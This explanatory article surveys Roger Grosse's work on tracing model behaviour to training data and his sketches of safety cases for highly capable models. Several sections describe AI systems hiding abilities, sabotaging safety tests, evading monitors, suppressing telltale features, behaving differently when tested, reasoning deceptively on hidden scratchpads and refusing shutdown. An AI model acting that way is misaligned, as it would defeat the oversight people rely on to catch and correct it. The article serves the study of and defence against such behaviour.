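For alignment, the study's most important limitation is that it examined only pretrained models. The responses it analyzed came from a fine-tuned assistant larger than any of the four models. The results therefore concern how a model learned during pretraining to produce a response such as the refusal to be shut down, but do not explain why the finished assistant gave that response. All the models were research models, separate from those behind the commercial Claude.

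In *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, its summary of the study, Anthropic said it was "even more excited" about extending the method to fine-tuning, where any of several training objectives could have surprising effects. Fine-tuning is harder to analyse because many parameter settings fit the small dataset equally well, and which one training reaches depends on everything the model learned in pretraining. The later tests described below used open models, so they do not show what attribution would find in Claude.

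### Making the search cheaper

Grosse also co-authored *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024), an attempt to remove the main bottleneck, the training gradients. The paper presented LoGra, which compresses each gradient to a few thousand numbers per layer or module and saves it to disk. A new query then only has to be compared with the stored numbers.

This kind of compression usually involves computing the full gradient and multiplying it by an enormous projection matrix. LoGra instead uses the same product structure as K-FAC to shrink a layer's inputs and output gradients separately before multiplying them. In one example with an 8-billion-parameter model, the projection matrices take up about 1 gigabyte instead of 128 terabytes.

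Choe and colleagues ran LoGra on Llama3-8B-Instruct with a billion tokens of web text. It compared about 79,000 pairs of queries and training sequences per second, nearly 6,500 times as many as EK-FAC. They estimated that 256 queries would take EK-FAC 11,300 hours on one high-end graphics processor. At LoGra's speed the comparisons would take under two hours, after a single pass of about 59 hours to compute the gradients and store them in 3.5 terabytes. But the EK-FAC runs handled only four queries at a time, so the 2023 study's rank-32 batching would probably narrow the gap.

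In the 2023 study, Grosse and colleagues doubted that such compression would work, because preconditioning makes most directions in parameter space about equally important. Choe and colleagues replied that damping already suppresses the directions with little curvature, so discarding some of them should do limited harm. In tests on three small models, with up to 1,800 retraining runs, LoGra was slightly less accurate than EK-FAC but clearly better than the other methods.

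Choe and colleagues could not retrain the large models, so they judged the results for those models by reading the top sequences. For Llama, these often resembled the response in subject or style. For Pythia-1.4B, a weaker model, they more often had no visible connection to the response. Choe and colleagues suggest that this may be because the model's responses were incoherent, or because the billion tokens contained nothing relevant. The sequences may also have influenced the responses in ways a human reader cannot see.

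### Tests that retrain the model

Removing the sequences and training again separates real influence from error. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this for 15 grammatical phenomena, using EK-FAC scores adjusted so that sentences with large gradients did not dominate. They trained five models of 67 million parameters on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. They tested the models' grammar with pairs such as "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" and the same sentence ending in "herself", checking which sentence the model assigned a higher probability.

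For each phenomenon, Dai and colleagues first excluded sentences that directly contained the construction. They then removed the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained the models from scratch. For every phenomenon and in all five models, accuracy fell further than it did after removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing sentences chosen for shared vocabulary lowered accuracy less. Accuracy on the other phenomena fell by a median of only 0.3 points when the evidence for one was removed.

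This is strong evidence that the ranking identifies text that matters in training, which the PBRF comparison could not show. But it concerns large groups of sentences and does not establish that a score predicts the size of an effect. The largest drops were generally on phenomena that the models had barely learned, where a small disturbance may change the result. Dai and colleagues also did not check by hand how many direct examples their filters had missed.

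Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, asked whether the sentences that influence functions rank highest contain the property they are supposed to explain. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a given grammatical construction or fact. They looked at queries that only the model trained on the full data got right. If influence functions work as people usually assume, they should rank the removed sentences highest for these queries.

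On average, text containing the relevant construction or fact ranked higher than other text, but its share of the top ten varied widely. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the construction. For reflexives such as "himself", at most 30% did, compared with 100% for a simple word-matching search. For facts, the best results were 35% in one corpus and 26% in another. Among three ways of handling curvature, K-FAC was the most consistent, and using no curvature correction was the worst. Sindlinger and colleagues applied K-FAC to compressed gradients and left out the eigenvalue correction, so these figures do not measure the 2023 method exactly.

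The method may have worked despite a low figure. Many of the other top sentences had related grammar, and Dai and colleagues found by retraining that such indirect evidence can matter a great deal. Removing the sentences that supported the facts lowered accuracy by less than four points, which suggests that the models could get the answers in other ways. With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connected, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both.

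The top-ten figures come from comparing a correct sentence with an incorrect version of it. Someone investigating a strange response from an assistant will often have no such pair to compare, and for reflexives and one other construction, the correct sentence alone was not enough to find the relevant text.

### Attribution for fine-tuned models

A single response is also a narrow way to define a trait such as malice or flattery. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, replaced the response with a concept vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to the trait. The study preconditioned the gradient of the activation along that direction and left the rest of the calculation unchanged.

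Kowal and colleagues tested the method on emergent misalignment, where training on narrow bad behaviour spreads to unrelated situations. They fine-tuned open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on four datasets, including bad medical advice and insecure code. Half of each dataset was harmless. They ranked the examples by influence, removed the top ones, retrained, and had another language model score the retrained models for traits such as "evil". Every method reduced the trait substantially. In the main tests on the 7-billion-parameter model, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets.

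Concept Influence was no faster than ordinary influence functions, taking 1,170 seconds per 1,000 examples compared with 1,161. But Kowal and colleagues showed that two much simpler techniques approximate it. The faster one, which took 57 seconds, only measures how strongly each training example activates the concept vector. According to FAR.AI's summary of *Concept Influence*, these techniques stay competitive when the training and test material are closely matched. The material may not match in the cases where attribution would be most useful, when the cause of a behaviour looks nothing like the behaviour.

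Results on more ordinary fine-tuning data are less encouraging. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, studied broad habits that the open model OLMo picks up in fine-tuning, such as using bold type or telling users that their feelings are valid. They removed the examples that many standard attribution methods selected and retrained the model, but most of the habits hardly changed. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effect of reweighting or filtering a language model's data.

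The two sets of results probably differ because of the data. In Kowal and colleagues' tests, half of each dataset consisted of deliberately bad examples, so there was a definite cause to find and remove. The diffuse influence found in the 2023 study suggests that when many examples each contribute a little to a behavior, it may survive the removal of any particular group of them.

Disagreement between methods also makes misuse possible when attribution is used to decide who or what is responsible for a model's behaviour. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim and ignore negative results from the others.

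## Grosse's public views on AI safety and research priorities

Grosse lists four research questions on his university page: how to trace a model's behaviour to its training data, how to assure the safety of AI systems powerful enough for strategic deception, how to get reliable information from models that people do not fully trust, and how to remove dangerous or unwanted knowledge from a trained model efficiently. Given the pace of AI progress, he writes, alignment "seems like the most important thing we can be working on now". The page is undated but mentions a fellowship he received in 2024.

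In his Future of Life Institute profile, written while he was an assistant professor, Grosse argued that people had built dangerous technologies before, but none that deliberately pursued long-term goals at odds with human goals. He thought machines smarter than humans would probably arrive "in the next few decades" and that a good outcome depended on preparing well in advance.

In that profile, his group's safety plans included prover-verifier games, in which a weaker network learns to check a stronger one. Grosse also wanted to know when training is likely to produce mesa-optimizers, trained systems that themselves search for ways to reach a goal, possibly one their developers did not intend. The group's other plans were to develop better tools for understanding networks and to better understand scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's size, training and performance that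 forecasters use to estimate progress.

Grosse's current question about models that people do not fully trust carries over his earlier work on prover-verifier games. In theory, the two networks in such a game will have found a working proof system once they reach equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only its own strategy. Training may stop before that point, so the theory does not necessarily apply to a trained model. His list of research priorities no longer includes scaling laws and now includes removing knowledge from models. Researchers described two approaches to removal on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, in December 2025 and July 2026. They confined dangerous knowledge to particular parameters or modules, which developers could then delete or switch off.

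### The 2024 essay on safety cases

Grosse discussed strategic deception at length in *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, an essay Anthropic published on the same blog in November 2024. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, a scale Anthropic introduced in 2023 in version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The scale is loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels and sets stricter precautions for more dangerous models. The essay concerns ASL-4 models, which might enable catastrophic cyberattacks or biological weapons, copy themselves and survive in the real world without help, or carry out AI research on their own.

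A model that capable might also be able to sabotage tests of its safety, for example by hiding its abilities or interfering with monitoring. A month before the essay appeared, Grosse and Duvenaud published *Sabotage Evaluations for Frontier Models* with Anthropic's alignment team. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Safeguarding the future* describes it as an initial framework for evaluating such risks. Sabotage evaluations measure what a model could do if it tried. In the essay, Grosse asked what a developer could argue about a model that has these abilities.

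The essay presents hypothetical examples, and Grosse states that it is neither Anthropic's policy nor a prediction of it. He wrote that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk". He thought a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety was probably infeasible and aimed for arguments that others could check.

For every sketch, developers should read the transcripts of failed tasks to confirm that the model really tried, test several model sizes, and use the best available prompting and fine-tuning. They should also avoid training the model on any measurement that the safety case relies on. The AI control sketch is an argument that restrictions and monitoring would prevent catastrophic harm even if the model were malign. The interpretability and incentives sketches are meant to establish more about the model itself.

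### Looking for sabotage inside the model

The interpretability sketch uses sparse autoencoders or similar tools to break a model's internal activity into features, each ideally corresponding to one recognisable concept. Developers would look for features associated with deception, malign planning or harmful intent and monitor them while people use the model.

The central claim is that the model could not sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without triggering this monitor and a detailed review of the session. To support this claim, developers would study model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. If switching off a feature stops the misbehaviour, that feature probably helps to cause it. To check the whole method, a red team would try to build a model organism that misbehaves in some specific context without the tests catching it.

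Another claim in the sketch is that the model cannot, without being detected, change its apparent abilities or motives depending on whether it is being tested. To check this, developers would strengthen or weaken features related to testing and deployment and see whether the model's behaviour changed. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, asked why this was necessary if monitoring continues during deployment. One reason is that the evidence for the monitor comes from tests, so a model that behaved differently in them could make the monitor look better than it is.

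A capable model might also learn to suppress the features that would give it away. Grosse thought that doing this without any training signal would take abilities well beyond what was plausible, but he noted that a real safety case would have to justify that assumption. One commenter proposed asking Claude to write a travel guide to San Francisco while activating its Golden Gate Bridge feature as little as possible, then seeing whether larger models are better at it.

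Grosse acknowledged that reliable warning features are hard to find and may not separate harmful contexts from harmless ones. For instance, a feature that represents deception might also activate when a model edits a crime novel. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists the same difficulty as unsolved: how to tell features that recognise deception from mechanisms that generate it. Grosse also warned that model organisms may not become misaligned in the way a real model would.

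The most serious reply on LessWrong argued that switching off a feature can show that it contributed to sabotage in the tested models, but not that sabotage is impossible without it, which the safety case requires. Another combination of features might produce the same behaviour, or researchers might have missed the relevant ones. The commenter expected the evidence to weaken as models became able to commit sabotage in more ways, which is when developers would need it most.

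Another commenter thought strong enough results could largely answer this. If researchers found one feature that was necessary for every act of sabotage across a diverse and realistic set of model organisms, without much fitting to those cases, the commenter would be more than 80% confident that monitoring it would catch any particular attempt. The commenter estimated that such monitoring, combined with convincing proof and a shutdown, would cut the risk more than fivefold, but doubted that researchers would find such a feature and worried about false alarms.

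The sketch has only three model organisms, and a third commenter guessed that success on all three would still leave roughly a one-in-three chance of complete failure in deployment. The concern is sound. Even if the deployed model were a random draw from the same population, three successes out of three would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a failure rate as high as 63%. A model that became misaligned on its own would probably not be a random draw.

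Researchers have since developed other ways to monitor a model's internals. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes simple classifiers that check a layer's activity for malicious intent, methods that trace the interactions between features, and methods that flag any unusual activity. The last approach partly avoids the objection about missed features because nobody has to identify the dangerous feature in advance, but unusual activity is often harmless.

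### Checking whether training rewards deception

In the incentives sketch, developers look for reasons why training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would make a model deceptive. In RLHF, developers train a reward model on human judgements, use it to score the assistant's responses, and adjust the assistant to give high-scoring kinds of response more often.

The assistant reasons on a secret scratchpad before it answers. The reward model receives only the answer, so training does not directly penalise deceptive reasoning on the scratchpad. Researchers sort the samples by whether the reasoning is deceptive or honest, compare the average reward of each group, and track whether deception becomes more common during training.

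They also compare groups of similar samples, because an overall average can hide a problem. Suppose honest reasoning earns 0.70 on average and deceptive reasoning 0.60, but on one per cent of tasks deception earns 0.90 and honesty 0.50. Training could still teach the model to deceive on those tasks.

In the sketch, Grosse concludes that if deception earns no advantage anywhere, it is unlikely to become the model's main strategy in deployment. This conclusion depends on several assumptions that he left open. The scratchpad may not contain all of the model's reasoning, and a habit learned in training may not carry over to new situations. The pretrained model could also be deceptive before RLHF begins, and that possibility would need a separate argument.

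A LessWrong commenter objected to the scratchpad assumption, arguing that if every model in the experiment were already scheming in hidden computation, researchers would be comparing visible deception with hidden deception that they mistook for honesty. The commenter suggested building tasks that a model can game by reasoning about its training, then training some models to reason deceptively on the scratchpad and others not to. If the deceptive reasoners scored higher, that would support the assumption that rewards for hidden deception also show up as rewards for visible deception.

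Later experiments at Anthropic give this assumption mixed support. In March 2025, researchers trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to use paraphrased versions of its scratchpads and found no loss of performance, which is some evidence against a hidden code in the wording. The next month, Anthropic reported that reasoning models do not always state their reasoning accurately. In October 2025, researchers tried to train models to reason about malicious tasks without being detected, but monitoring both the reasoning and the outputs prevented this in the models of that time. A scratchpad can therefore be informative but incomplete, while an argument from incentives depends on it being nearly complete.

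*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) contains a different incentives argument, based on training AI systems to debate each other in front of a judge. A developer would have to show that training had come close to the debate game's equilibrium, that near equilibrium the system makes mistakes in only a small fraction of cases, that the error rate stays under a limit during deployment, and that errors at that rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. The argument also assumes that human judgements reliably reward correct answers. Prover-verifier games also leave open the first requirement, that actual training comes close to equilibrium.

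### Replies to safety cases in general

Engineers have written safety cases since 1965, when the British nuclear industry formally adopted them. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers have borrowed the name and reputation but little of the method. In aerospace, they point out, engineers argue that an engine is safe to use because they reduced its hazards at each stage of design, and testing is only one part of that argument. In most AI safety cases, researchers start with a finished model and argue that it is safe because nobody found a serious problem with it.

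Feakins and colleagues mention Grosse's essay only in passing, so their criticism fits some parts of it better than others. It applies to the interpretability sketch, whose evidence comes largely from examining a model after training. But they also say a safety case should address whether training pipelines encourage deception, and the incentives sketch addresses that question. Neither sketch includes the record Feakins and colleagues want of decisions from the start of development until the system is retired.

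British safety regulation also requires an organisation to reduce the remaining risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Feakins and colleagues concede that this test is hard to apply to catastrophic AI risks, because even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe carries effectively infinite harm. They also expect many quantitative engineering methods to transfer poorly to AI.

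Safety researchers disagree about how much safety cases would help even if the method were sound. One commenter on LessWrong estimated that the risk of AI catastrophe would halve if companies routinely published and updated real safety cases as detailed as Grosse's sketches. After another commenter objected that many other factors matter at least as much, the first lowered the estimated reduction to about 25%. The first commenter also expected companies to write such cases late and in a hurry.

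A more pessimistic argument holds that companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance cases if very capable AI arrives within a few years. Such a case would need security strong enough to stop the most capable states from stealing the model, and evidence that the model is not scheming. Suppose a company wants the risk below 0.25% and favourable results have reduced the probability of scheming to 3%. It would still have to cut the risk about twelvefold, through control measures or independent evidence. Otherwise it would have to stop, perhaps for years, while less cautious competitors carried on. Anyone who finds this convincing has reason to prefer research that helps a rushed company choose better precautions to research that helps only a company willing to wait.

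Anthropic's practice has moved away from the kind of case Grosse sketched. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), in force when the essay appeared, Anthropic renewed a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels". In the first version, the company had also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, the May 2025 version did not publicly define ASL-4, although Anthropic was by then treating Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels work.

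In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of misaligned actions by the company's deployed models contributing to a later catastrophe. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the report. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not yet require such a report, because Anthropic (2025) had determined that Opus 4 fell short of the ASL-4 threshold for AI research.

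In a November 2025 talk, *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Sam Bowman said Anthropic had originally planned to rest its case on three largely independent arguments, including that the model lacked the ability to commit catastrophic sabotage and that it had no intention of doing so. He said this plan was not currently very workable. Version 3.0 of the policy, from February 2026, requires Anthropic to publish risk reports every three to six months. These reports estimate how large a danger is but, unlike a safety case, don't have to establish that it is small enough. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, still covers several matters Grosse had left open, including how the company monitors training and how well the model can reason without showing its reasoning.

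### Changes from training and rare behaviours

Grosse's AI2050 project on safety cases addresses two problems, according to Schmidt Sciences. One is to determine which properties of a model changed during a particular stage of training. The incentives sketch illustrates the need for this, because it examines RLHF but has to assume that the pretrained model was not already deceptive. If developers could identify everything each stage changed, they could concentrate on those changes instead of retesting the whole model. In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported progress on a related task with introspection adapters, which train a language model to report behaviours it learned in fine-tuning.

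The project's other problem is to find rare behaviours, such as carrying out a malign plan, or to put a limit on their probability. Ordinary testing is weak here because even if n random tests produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. A million tests without a failure could therefore still mean about 3,000 failures in a billion uses, and this assumes that the tests resemble real use.

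Stephen Zhao, Rob Brekelmans and colleagues at Toronto, including Grosse, developed a way to search for such outputs in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024). Let p(s) be the probability that a model gives response s, and let φ(s) be a score that is high for the responses researchers want to find. They try to sample from

σ(s) = p(s)φ(s) / Z, where Z is the sum of p(s)φ(s) over all responses.

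If φ is 1 for harmful responses and 0 for the rest, σ contains only harmful responses, in the same proportions as the model would produce them, and Z is the probability that the model gives a harmful response.

φ usually scores a complete response, but a language model writes one token at a time. Sequential Monte Carlo, an established statistical method, develops many partial responses in parallel, periodically dropping the unpromising ones and copying the promising ones. To decide which are promising, Zhao and colleagues train a twist function, which estimates the average final score across the ways the model might complete a partial response.

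For example, suppose a model gives a story a dark opening 1% of the time, and 10% of those stories end violently, while stories with other openings never do. Random sampling finds a violent story about once in 1,000 attempts. A perfect twist function gives a dark opening a score of 0.1 and any other opening zero. If the function also guides the choice of each next word, every finished story is violent. The sampler records how much it favoured each choice and uses these weights to recover the true probability, 0.001.

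Twist functions are imperfect in practice, so Zhao and colleagues also worked out how to measure the error. The estimate of Z is correct on average, so the average of its logarithm cannot exceed the true log Z, which gives a lower bound. They obtained an upper bound by including an exact sample from σ among the partial responses. The gap between the bounds indicates how well the sampler is working. In tests on small models, the method was effective at drawing undesirable outputs from a pretrained model, writing reviews with a chosen sentiment, and filling in missing text.

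In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), Zhao, Grosse and colleagues used the same idea in training. A learned sampler searches for low-reward responses, and training then makes them less likely. Standard reinforcement learning mainly raises the average reward and can leave rare failures uncorrected. The new method gave a better trade-off between average reward and the probability of bad outputs.

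A safety case needs the upper bound, which is harder to get because researchers have no exact sample of a behaviour that nobody has observed. The lower bound can show that a model is dangerous, but a low value may only mean that the search failed. In February 2025, researchers at Anthropic took another approach, using even very limited test sets to forecast whether a risk will appear after deployment. Such forecasts assume that the model behaves much the same in deployment as in the tests, but a model capable of strategic deception might behave differently.
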